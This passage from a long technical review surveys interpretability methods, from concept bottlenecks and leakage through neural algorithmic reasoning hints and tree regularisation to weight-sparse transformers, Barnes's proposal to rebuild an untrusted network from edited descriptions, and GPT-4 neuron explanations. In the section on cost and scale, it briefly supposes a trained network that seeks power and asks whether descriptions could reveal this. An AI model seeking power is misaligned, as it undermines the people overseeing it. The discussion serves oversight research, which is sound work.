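| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9 | 3.1 |
| Standard, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5 | 9.3 |
| Multi-task, no bottleneck | 0.425 | 16.2 | – |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on X-rays, but it added 2 to 7 percentage points of error on birds. The advantage is that a person can correct a concept and see how the answer changes. When the experimenters replaced two predicted concepts with their true values, the typical error on X-rays fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

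This did not work for every bottleneck. In a joint network with λ = 0.01, supplying the true concepts slightly increased the error. The answer still depended on the concept units, but training had put so little weight on the concept labels that the units did not match them well.

A bottleneck can also help correct an existing network. In *Intervening in Black Box*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a bottleneck to imitate an image classifier on classes the classifier often confused. They removed the concepts that contributed most to errors, then trained the classifier to match the corrected outputs, which improved its accuracy by at most 2.64%. Because the last step supervises only outputs, it does not make the classifier compute its answers from the concepts.

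### Concept leakage

A bottleneck controls which units the answer depends on, but those units can still carry information beyond the concepts they are meant to represent, which researchers call concept leakage. Suppose the unit for "has red wings" outputs 0.91 for one species and 0.93 for another. Both values mean yes, but the rest of the network can use the difference to tell the species apart.

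Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) show this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5 from the dataset and used "is a 4" and "is a 5" as the only concepts. Both concepts are false for every remaining digit, so their true values give no information about whether a digit is odd or even, and a classifier that relies on them should be right 50% of the time. They trained g to predict the two concepts, froze it, and trained f to predict odd or even from g's two probabilities. The network was right 69% of the time.

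The probabilities leak information because they vary with the image's position relative to the boundary between "4" and "not 4", which preserves some of the differences between the other digits. Since g was trained without labels for odd and even, the leakage did not require training on the final task.

Leakage can also hide a gap in the description. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, networks had to decide whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the bottleneck had units only for the signs of the first two. The networks were scored by AUC, the probability that a random "yes" example receives a higher score than a random "no" example, with ties counting as half. When the first two signs differ, the answer depends on the third number, so knowing only those two signs allows an AUC of at most 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999, so its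 two units must have carried information about the third number, although they were labeled only as the signs of the first two.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) introduced a score for this extra information, which Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) use in *CBM-Bench* in the following form:

**Leakage of a concept = max( 0, ( I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y) ) / H(y) )**

Here I(ĉ; y) measures how much the predicted concept reveals about the answer y, I(c; y) measures how much the true concept reveals, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the answer. In the digit experiment I(c; y) is zero, so everything the predictions reveal about whether a digit is odd or even counts as leakage.

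### Attempts to prevent leakage

Training g before the final task, as in the digit experiment, does not prevent leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues also tried adding an unlabelled unit to the three-number network to represent the missing concept, but it did not do so reliably. Its AUC for predicting the third sign averaged 0.4, where guessing gives 0.5, and varied widely between runs.

They then tested concept whitening, which makes the concept representations uncorrelated, but they could still predict each concept from the parts of the network assigned to other concepts. Correlation measures only linear relationships. For example, a number drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 is uncorrelated with its square, even though it determines the square.

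Rounding each concept to yes or no removes small differences, such as that between 0.91 and 0.93. Alshami and colleagues found that rounding reduced leakage in image classifiers but often lowered accuracy and made training harder. Rounding does not remove all leakage, however. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts could together reveal a surprising amount about an image.

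Independent training also limits the damage from leakage, because f learns only from true concepts and so cannot learn what the extra information in g's predictions means. On the bird photographs, the independently trained network had an error of 24.0%, compared with 19.9% for the joint network. Some of the joint network's advantage may therefore have come from leakage.

Another approach adds a side channel, a direct route from the input to the answer, so that the concept units don't have to carry information missing from the concept list. But Koh and colleagues warn that a person can then no longer change one concept cleanly, because the side channel may also carry information about the listed concepts.

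A side channel can also make the leakage score misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports an average score of 0.0523 for a standard bottleneck and 0.0017 for a design called ECBM. ECBM scored lower because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage more directly by shuffling the concept labels among the training examples and retraining the network. The shuffled labels contain no information about the image or the answer, so high accuracy would indicate leakage. A new design that models the dependencies between concepts showed no leakage in this test or a second one. A label-free bottleneck, which does not use human concept labels, leaked strongly because its final layer predicted the answer from continuous concept activations.

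### Training on the steps of an algorithm

Concept labels usually describe one stage of a computation. Researchers in neural algorithmic reasoning supervise a sequence of stages by training networks to carry out classical algorithms for tasks such as sorting. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) provides data for 30 textbook algorithms, including the algorithm's intermediate states, known as hints, for each input.

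The network is usually a graph neural network, which keeps a list of activations for each node of a graph and updates them by passing messages between nodes. It uses the same weights at every step, so it can run for more steps on larger inputs. After each step it predicts the next hints, which become part of its input for the following step.

Breadth-first search, for example, explores a graph outward from a starting node. Suppose a graph has the connections 1–2, 1–3, 2–4, 3–4 and 4–5, and the search starts at node 1. At first, every node points to itself. When the search reaches a node, that node instead points to its parent, the lowest-numbered neighbour in the previous layer.

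| Step | Nodes reached | Node 2 points to | Node 3 points to | Node 4 points to | Node 5 points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The last row of pointers is the output, and the earlier rows are hints. The loss covers both:

**Total loss = output loss + Σ hint loss at step t, summed over all steps**

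The network predicts yes or no for whether the search has reached each node, and it chooses each pointer from among all the nodes, so both predictions are trained with a form of cross-entropy loss. Suppose at step 2 the network gives a probability of 0.9 that the search has reached node 4, and 0.6 that node 4 points to node 2. If both are true, these predictions add −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11 and −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51 to the loss. Marking node 5 as reached too early, at step 2, would also add to the loss, even if the network's final pointers were correct.

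*The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024) converts the same traces into text for language models, for instance by printing the list after each step of a sort. Training a model to write such a trace supervises its output but not its activations.

### Whether networks follow the hints

Veličković and colleagues expected hints to be essential for progress, but their networks also pass hidden activations between steps. These activations can carry information that the hints leave out, much as the unaligned components can in IIT.

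In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) found that a standard network used this freedom. They trained it on insertion sort, which builds a sorted list by inserting one element at a time. The output loss fell quickly while the hint loss hardly changed. They also applied the network's output decoder after every step on 64 lists of 16 numbers. After step 4, the decoder gave a fully sorted list for 32 of them, while insertion sort itself never finished before step 14.

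This is good evidence that the network did not follow insertion sort, but it does not show which method the network used instead. The loss curves also cover only 1,000 training updates, compared with 10,000 in the original benchmark, so longer training might have reduced the hint loss further.

Hints are often unnecessary for accuracy. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (2022) found that they mostly lowered accuracy on inputs unlike the training data. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2023) kept the computation normally used to predict hints and feed them back, but trained the networks without a loss on the values it produced. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, on inputs with 64 nodes after training on inputs with at most 16. Hint-ReLIC trains the network on hints and also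 teaches it to ignore data irrelevant to the current step.

| Algorithm | Standard hints | Hint-ReLIC | No hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.64 | 99.00 | 99.95 |
| Dijkstra (shortest paths from one node) | 93.41 | 97.74 | 96.97 |
| Floyd–Warshall (shortest paths between all nodes) | 46.51 | 72.23 | 42.16 |
| Strongly connected components | 38.53 | 76.79 | 66.38 |
| Insertion sort | 75.28 | 92.70 | 90.67 |
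| Heapsort | 32.12 | 95.16 | 90.67 |

Training without hints beat standard hints on 14 of 18 tasks. Four of those wins come from a single no-hint sorting result, which Rodionov and Prokhorenkova compare with networks trained on four sorting algorithms. Hint-ReLIC beat the no-hint networks on 14 of the 17 tasks for which it had scores. An additional loss raised the no-hint sorting score to 98.74, the highest of all the sorting scores. This loss encouraged similar activations for lists whose elements are in the same relative order. Any comparison-based sorting method treats such lists the same way, so the loss does not favour one algorithm.

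The no-hint network settled most of its sorting output in the first few steps, which suggests that it worked on many elements in parallel. Such networks may be poorly suited to following insertion sort one element at a time. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova suggest that even when a network predicts the hints, it may treat them as a task unrelated to the output.

### Forcing the network through discrete steps

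A stricter design removes the hidden activations that let a network bypass the hints. *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) requires every node and connection to be in one of a fixed set of states after each step. In breadth-first search, for example, the states record whether the search has reached a node and which connection leads to its parent. Quantities such as distances stay separate from these states, and the network can change them only through simple operations such as adding or moving. Each node also receives exactly one message per step.

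Trained with hints on graphs of at most 16 nodes, these networks made no errors on six graph tasks from the benchmark *SALSA-CLRS* (2023), whose test graphs had up to 1,600 nodes. On the largest graphs, an ordinary network got 98.5% of the pointers in breadth-first search right but did not get every pointer right on any graph. Without discrete states, the new design did no better than ordinary networks.

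Discrete states also make it possible to check the algorithm. The next state depends only on the current states and one message, so there are finitely many cases. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova checked every case in their trained networks, so they could guarantee correct execution on graphs of any size if the networks run for the right number of steps. This is much stronger evidence of correctness than a high score on sampled inputs.

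The discrete design still needed the hints. Without them, networks trained on breadth-first search never reached a perfect score, even on validation data. The best networks used their k states to number the layers around the starting node, and made errors on nodes farther than k from it.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos applied the same idea to insertion sort. Each position has one of six roles, such as "the element now being inserted", and values can move only between neighbouring positions. After training on lists of 16 numbers, the network correctly sorted every test list of 16, 64 or 128 numbers and matched all the intermediate roles.

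That result also depended on an extra loss for the global unit, which collects information from the whole list. The loss trained this unit to detect when the current insertion had ended. Without it, the network sorted no lists correctly, even of length 16, although it still had labels for every role and value. The experimenters also supplied the result of each comparison between neighbours. The network therefore followed the algorithm only when people had built much of it into the architecture and training.

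### Penalising reliance on irrelevant inputs

Labeling an intermediate value does not specify which parts of the input should determine it. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. In 2026, Alshami and colleagues found that concept predictions still often relied on the wrong parts of an image. To test reliance on backgrounds, Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto backgrounds that matched the species in training but not in testing. The joint bottleneck's error was 48.2%, compared with 62.7% for a standard network, so concept labels reduced this reliance but did not remove it.

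Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, let a person mark irrelevant inputs directly. Their loss penalises the input gradient, which measures how much the network's output changes when an input changes slightly:

**Total loss = cross-entropy + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d ( A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷ_nk )² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²**

A_nd is 1 if the person marks feature d of example n as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. x_nd is the value of that feature, and ŷ_nk is the probability the network gives to class k. The middle term is large if the log probabilities are sensitive to marked features. The last term is a standard penalty on large weights θ.

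One experiment added a small grey square to a corner of each handwritten digit. In training, the square's brightness was 255 − 25y for digit y, so a 3 always came with a brightness of 180. In testing, it was random. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but only 55% in testing, compared with 96% on digits without squares. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, reports that penalising the gradients at the squares restored test accuracy to its usual level. This is convincing evidence that the network's method changed, because testing with random squares measures its reliance on them independently of the gradients penalised in training.

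The penalty can also determine which of two valid rules a network learns. Ross and colleagues made small coloured images that a network could classify either by whether the four corners matched or by whether three pixels in the top row all differed. Networks trained normally always learned the corner rule, while those penalised for relying on the corners learned the top-row rule. This required marking the corners in about 1,000 images, or only 50 if every training batch included some of the marked images.

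If nobody knows which inputs are misleading, the experimenter can train one network, mark the inputs with the largest gradients, and train another network that avoids them. On the digits with grey squares, one repetition was enough to restore accuracy. A person still has to judge which of the resulting networks bases its predictions on the best reasons. Ross also notes that it is hard to specify which inputs to mark when single inputs, such as pixels, mean little to people, and that gradients describe only the effect of small changes to the inputs.

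### Why relevance says less than an algorithm

A list of relevant inputs does not specify how the network should combine them. In the digit grid with 2 and 5 in the top row and 8 and 1 in the bottom row, a person could mark the 8 and the 1 as irrelevant, but that would not specify that the 2 selects a position and the 5 is the answer. Maps of relevant inputs can also change while a network's answers on the available data stay the same.

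Even if the relevance of each input to a network perfectly matches the description, the network may use a different algorithm from the one described. For example, the one-step and two-step networks for adding three digits both compute x + y + z, so the gradient of the output with respect to each digit is 1 in both networks, and no penalty on input gradients can distinguish them.

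## Training for a simple description that is not fixed in advance

The methods described so far need a person to supply at least part of the description, even if only a list of irrelevant inputs. When nobody knows a good description, researchers can reward a network for having a simple one and let training determine which one. They must choose how to measure simplicity, such as by the number of questions in a decision tree or connections in a circuit.

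That choice can decide which algorithm a network learns. To add three digits, the one-step network needs four nonzero weights: three into the unit that holds x + y + z, and one from that unit to the output. The two-step network needs five: two into the unit for x + y, one into the unit for z, and two to the output. A limit of four nonzero weights would rule out the two-step method, even if a researcher preferred it.

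### Tree regularisation

A decision tree reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) trained networks whose predictions a small tree can imitate, so that a person could work through the questions by hand. They measured a tree's complexity by its average path length, the average number of questions needed per input.

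Suppose a tree answers yes only if three conditions hold, and checks them in turn, stopping at the first that fails. If half the inputs fail the first check and half of the rest fail the second, the average path length is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.75. Wu and colleagues preferred average path length to the total number of questions in the tree, because an accurate tree may need complicated branches for a few unusual inputs.

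The loss for a network with weights W is:

**Total loss = prediction loss + λ · Ω(W)**

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty and Ω(W) is the average path length. Measuring it takes three steps:

1. Run the network on a set of training inputs and round each prediction to yes or no.
2. Fit a decision tree to those predictions, and remove branches that do not help on separate data.
3. Count the questions the tree asks for each input, and take the average.

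Fitting a tree is not differentiable, so Ω provides no gradient for training. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second, small network to predict the path length from the first network's weights. They trained it on weights from recent stages of training, random weights and weights from separate runs, each paired with its measured path length. The predicted length replaces Ω(W) in the loss, so gradient descent can adjust the first network's weights to shorten the tree. On a speech task, this added about 4% to the training time, because the second network needed only occasional retraining.

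In one experiment, recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step, predicted five outcomes for intensive-care patients with sepsis from hourly measurements. The table gives the AUC for one outcome, the need for mechanical ventilation. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The path lengths are totals for all five outcomes.

| Model | AUC for ventilation | Total average path length |
|---|---|---|
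| Decision tree trained directly on the data | 0.85 | 76.2 |
| Network with 100 units, no penalty | 0.88 | 94.2 |
| Network with 100 units, λ = 70 | 0.88 | 61.0 |
| Network with 100 units, λ = 2,000 | 0.83 | 48.2 |
| Network with 100 units, λ = 5,000 | 0.68 | 26.1 |
| Network with 100 units, λ = 8,000 | 0.50 | 13.4 |
| Network with 5 units, no penalty | 0.88 | 45.4 |

A moderate penalty shortened the paths by about a third without reducing accuracy, while the strongest made the network useless. For networks of the same size, at short path lengths, tree regularisation gave better predictions than standard penalties on large weights. But the last row shows that using a much smaller network could work as well or better.

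### What the tree leaves out

*Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019) explains that the tree's accuracy setting stays fixed during training to force the tree to model the network well. The trees gave the same answer as their networks on 81% to 93% of test examples across all the tasks, so a person who follows a tree will still sometimes reach a different answer from the network.

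The trees were still informative. A sepsis specialist found it sensible that the ventilation tree used information about breathing and blood gases. The tree for deaths in hospital predicted high mortality for some young patients without organ failure and low mortality for others with it. These predictions led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data.

A tree describes only how outputs depend on inputs. As *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* points out, someone who has the tree but not the weights can only approximate the network's decision procedure. The penalty does not favour any internal method, because step 1 uses only the network's predictions, so the one-step and two-step addition networks would have the same path length.

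### Weight-sparse transformers

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) applies a simplicity constraint to the computation itself. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on Python code while holding most weights at zero. After each update, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started by keeping all the weights and lowered the number they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

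Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons. No one specifies which circuits should form, so researchers have to find them after training. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible continuations of a piece of code. For each task, they extracted a circuit by pruning:

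1. Give every node an on-off switch. A node here is very small, such as a single neuron or one channel of an attention head.
2. Replace the activation of each switched-off node with its average over the training text.
3. Train the switches, but not the model's weights, to lower both the task loss and the number of nodes that stay on.
4. Keep the smallest circuit that reaches a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

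They measured a circuit's size by its number of edges, the nonzero weights that connect its nodes. Circuits in a sparse model had about 16 times fewer edges than those in a dense model (one without the constraint) that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance, so the model needed them for the task.

### A circuit for closing strings

Text in Python code can begin with a single or a double quotation mark and must end with the same kind. Gao and colleagues traced the whole circuit for choosing the closing mark, which has 12 nodes and nine edges. It relies on an attention head, which compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier position and copies more of the "value" from positions where the two match well. The circuit has two stages:

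1. An early layer computes two signals at the opening mark. One is positive for both kinds of mark, so it shows where the text began. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. Its query is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text. A positive value leads to a double closing mark, and a negative value to a single one.

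Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One of its heads averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long nested list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make it close too many. Both predictions were right, and long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. The correct predictions are stronger evidence for this description of the circuit than its small size is, because they were tested on inputs unlike those used to find it.

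Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits, which they chose for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day of work. The parts of the string circuit have 41 edges in total, so the nine that matter are fairly easy to find. The bracket circuit's six channels have 283 edges, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without a specific task as a guide.

### Capability, simplicity and compute

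For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. This suggests that large sparse models could be capable and readable, but they require a lot of compute.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up those blocks. Gao and colleagues therefore think it is infeasible to build the most advanced models this way. They also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge in late 2026.

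Limiting activations instead of weights may take less compute. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories with 8,192 neurons per MLP layer, of which at most eight could be active at once. A language model wrote a description of each sampled neuron and used it to predict which new passages would activate the neuron. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model that predicted text equally well and had one-eighth as many neurons. A dense model with the same number of neurons scored 67%, so most of the improvement came from the limit on active neurons.

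Removing weights after training seems less effective. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained image classifier and then retrained it to recover accuracy. The remaining weights formed more distinct groups, but the circuits for recognizing each class had slightly more nodes than before. These circuits had fewer weights only because the whole network did.

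### Whether the small circuits are real

Zhang's result raises a question about the 16-fold reduction, because Gao and colleagues counted edges, and a sparse model has fewer edges everywhere. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the comparison on models trained on short stories but counted nodes instead. The sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

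However, Drori also found that pruning can produce circuits that work differently from the full model. In one task, the model had to continue "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". The examples used for pruning always paired a male name with a female one, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. Many pruning runs produced circuits that used this rule. The rule fails when both names have the same gender, but the full model was right on 81% of those cases, so it must have used another method.

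Pruning even found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. The ordinary pronoun task needed about 10 nodes. Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, but not necessarily that sparse training is. These experiments set switched-off nodes to zero rather than to their average values, which usually made the circuits smaller but may have made them less faithful.

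In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided pruning by studying one weight at a time. They set the weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for where the weight matters. The rule passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%.

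By this test, 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from a model by Gao and colleagues had a reliable description, as did 9.6% in a sparse model by Drori. The figures for two dense models were 1.5% and 0.4%. Sparse training made individual weights much easier to describe, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had no short description that passed. Knowing when a weight matters also does not explain what it contributes.

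### Connecting sparse models to dense ones

Because sparse models need so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using them to explain dense models. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between it and an existing dense model at each layer. The loss penalises inaccurate translations. It also penalises differences from the dense model's output when a run begins in one model and ends in the other.

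They then changed the sparse model's signal for the kind of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These are preliminary results for two tasks in four-layer models.

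A sparse model may also learn a different circuit from its dense counterpart. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models with about 416 million weights to predict the next step in short logic proofs. At 75% sparsity, a quarter of the weights are nonzero, which is a much weaker constraint than keeping one in 1,000. The circuits in the dense and 75% sparse models shared few groups of connections, sometimes barely more than expected by chance. Their most important attention heads seemed to overlap much more, but this depended largely on how the experimenters broke ties between heads with equal scores.

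*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains an existing dense model further to make its attention sparse while maintaining its performance. The resulting circuits had up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer edges. This avoids training a new model from scratch, but it simplifies only the attention pattern, not the MLP computation.

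### Choosing a description or a measure of simplicity

A description fixed in advance can be wrong or incomplete, and forcing a network to follow it can reduce accuracy, as with the concept bottlenecks for bird photographs. When the description is not fixed in advance, training can find a method that suits the data.

But optimizing the chosen measure of simplicity may not make a network easier to read. Gao and colleagues tested whether they could replace each node in a circuit with a simple on-off signal, which would make its meaning easier to state. The results were noisy, but greater weight sparsity generally made this replacement harder, even though it made the circuits smaller. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

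Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. If so, a strong enough simplicity requirement would make a model less capable, as the largest penalties did in the sepsis networks.

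## Rebuilding a network from descriptions of its components

Even when training favours a simple method, someone still has to work out what that method is. Beth Barnes posted *Reverse-engineering using interpretability* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, on 29 December 2021. She proposes describing each part of a trained network in words, correcting the description, and then training a new network whose parts work as described.

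### The five steps

Detecting cars in images serves as an example:

1. **Train an untrusted network** in the ordinary way on a large amount of data.
2. **Describe its components.** Interpretability tools, preferably automated ones, produce a text for each neuron, attention head or circuit. Some components might detect edges, others windows, wheels or car bodies, and a later one might combine these to detect whole cars.
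3. **Edit the description.** People look for anything that should work differently. If the car detector also relied on seeing a road, for example, they could remove the road from its description.
4. **Train a small model for each component** to imitate a person computing the described function. People mark which regions of an image contain edges, and one model learns to do the same. For the car detector, people read where the windows, wheels and bodies are, and write down where there are likely to be cars. Another model learns to produce the second text from the first.
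5. **Distil the assembly into one network**, which learns to match the assembly's outputs and costs about as much to run as the original.

The untrusted network supplies a way to divide up the task. It has learned from more data than any person could study, so nobody has to invent the algorithm from scratch.

Barnes also sketches a version that uses existing models. CLIP, a model that relates images to text, would replace each neuron in an early layer and output whether the image contains the feature that neuron detects. GPT-3 would then use those outputs to determine whether the features in later layers are present. This would not work as stated, partly because a yes-or-no output omits where the feature is in the image.

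### The safety argument

Misdescribing a neuron in a finished network doesn't change what the neuron does. Suppose a car detector also responds to a particular sticker, but its description mentions only cars. An audit based on that description would miss the response to the sticker. In a rebuild, people label only cars, so the new car detector should ignore the sticker. If the response to the sticker was useful for the task, the new network will be less accurate. Barnes therefore expects mistakes in the description to cause performance problems rather than safety problems.

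This conclusion depends on three premises:

- Each new part computes what its description states.
- Joining the parts preserves their meaning, so the descriptions together give a correct account of the assembly.
- Distillation preserves that account in the final network.

The parts may not match their descriptions. The proposal assumes that a model can learn to imitate people perfectly on inputs like the ones they labelled, but real models make some errors, and the assumption doesn't cover unfamiliar inputs. Verbal descriptions are also ambiguous. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) points out that "years between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include 2000 and 2003. Code would avoid this ambiguity, and IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, describes a system called MIPS that converts small trained networks into Python,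 but few people could write code for recognizing a wheel.

The parts may also leak information beyond their labels, as concept units can. Training each part on human answers rather than on the outputs of earlier parts, as in the independent training of concept bottlenecks, gives some protection against this. Using a large model such as GPT-3 as a part also weakens the premise, because it replaces one neuron with a whole network that nobody has described.

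Small errors can add up when the parts are joined. If an answer needed 100 parts to be right, and each independently matched its description 99% of the time, all of them would be right on only 37% of inputs. Later parts, which learned from correct human descriptions, would also receive the outputs of earlier models, including any mistakes.

Experience with sparse autoencoders suggests that this is a serious problem. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of features, most of them inactive at any time. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one into a language model usually lowered performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Inserting them in several layers could lower performance further. Sparse autoencoders approximate the activations directly, and a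 description in words would add further errors.

The weakest premise is that distillation keeps the description true. Distillation trains the final network only to match the assembly's outputs, and the one-step and two-step addition networks show that networks with the same outputs can use different methods. The final network could therefore compute in a way that nobody has described. Barnes suggests keeping the assembly so that people can run it on any example they want to check. This would reveal whether the final network's answer differs from the assembly's on that example, but not whether it reaches the same answer by a different method. Distillation with interchange interventions, which Wu and colleagues used for BERT, would train the final network more directly to keep the assembly's intermediate steps.

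Even if all three premises hold, lost performance may be hard to notice. For example, a component that recognizes a rare emergency might matter on only one input in a million. Leaving it out would hardly affect average accuracy, so a test could miss the loss.

Another way to try to recover lost performance is to add computation that nobody understands. Barnes suggests leaving some components as they are if they seem safe, or giving each described part extra inputs from a small unrestricted network, with a penalty to limit their use. These compromises would probably improve accuracy, but they would also create a side channel like the ones in concept bottlenecks, so an error in the description would not necessarily reduce performance.

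### Cost, scale and missing concepts

The basic proposal needs human labels for every component and a separate small model trained on each set of labels. To save labour, Barnes suggests training one general model on many descriptions, each paired with a person's attempts to follow it. That model could then carry out new descriptions without new labels. Distillation reduces the compute needed to run the result, but people must first build the compute-intensive assembly.

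Another difficulty is how finely to divide the network. A description such as "this part is 1 when both its inputs are 1" is exact and easy to reproduce, but a reader could not learn from millions of them whether the network as a whole seeks power. Larger components would make power-seeking easier to see, but they are harder to describe accurately, and a person may be unable to compute what they do. The safety argument needs descriptions that are exact enough to rebuild the network from and broad enough for a person to judge, and there may be no level of detail that meets both requirements.

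Some components may also represent concepts that people do not have. A person could then reproduce such a component only by following its low-level arithmetic, without understanding its purpose. Been Kim of Google DeepMind studied whether people can learn such concepts from the chess system AlphaZero. Grandmasters solved puzzles based on AlphaZero's concepts instead of reading explanations, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026). They got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested some explicit understanding, but it was difficult to tell how complete it was. People may therefore be able to imitate a component before anyone can describe it, which would be enough for the training step but would not provide a description to read or edit.

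Barnes acknowledges that the proposal may require more from interpretability than an audit does. An auditor can look for one kind of problem, but rebuilding a network takes a usable description of nearly everything in it.

### Scoring descriptions by simulation

Automated descriptions of neurons already existed when Barnes wrote. A system called MILAN finds the image regions that activate a neuron most and selects a description that fits them, as MIT CSAIL explains in *Demystifying machine-learning systems*. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, extended the idea to text and added a way to score the results. They used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model:

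1. GPT-4 receives passages of text with the neuron's activation at each token (a word or piece of a word), and writes a short explanation of what activates the neuron.
2. GPT-4 then receives only the explanation and other passages, and predicts the activation at each token. This is the simulation.
3. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations, with 1 for a perfect match.

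For example, suppose the explanation is "years" and the passage is "They met in 2001 again". If the true activations are 0, 0, 0, 8 and 2, and the simulated ones are 0, 0, 0, 10 and 0, the correlation is 0.97. The score is high even though the explanation doesn't account for the activation on "again".

Only about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, scored 0.8 or more. In a summary reposted by AI Singapore (2024), OpenAI acknowledges that most explanations scored poorly and that GPT-4's were worse than those written by people. Scores rose when GPT-4 revised its explanations after looking for counterexamples. They also rose when the experimenters trained the model being explained with a different activation function, so a network's readability depends partly on its design.

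Huang and colleagues checked 300 of the neuron explanations that had scored at least 0.8. For each explanation, they wrote sentences containing words that fit it and collected other text that activated the neuron it described. On average, the neuron responded to 64% of the examples that fit its explanation, and the explanation covered 50% of the examples that activated the neuron. One neuron labelled "days of the week" did not respond to "Thursday" in a test sentence. Random pairings of neurons and explanations scored zero on a combined measure, so the explanations did contain information about the neurons, but far too little to rebuild them accurately.

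Simulation scores can be high despite such errors because Bills and colleagues computed each score from five passages with the neuron's strongest activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001", which is wrong for half of the cases it covers. If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5% chance that the five random passages will reveal the mistake.

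Huang and colleagues also ran interchange interventions on tasks such as completing "The year after 2023 is". They found no evidence that single neurons had the causal role implied by the neurons' explanations. An explanation's plausibility is not, by itself, evidence that it is correct. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reviews cases in which standard methods gave plausible-looking explanations of untrained networks with random weights.

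### Replacing part of a language model with descriptions

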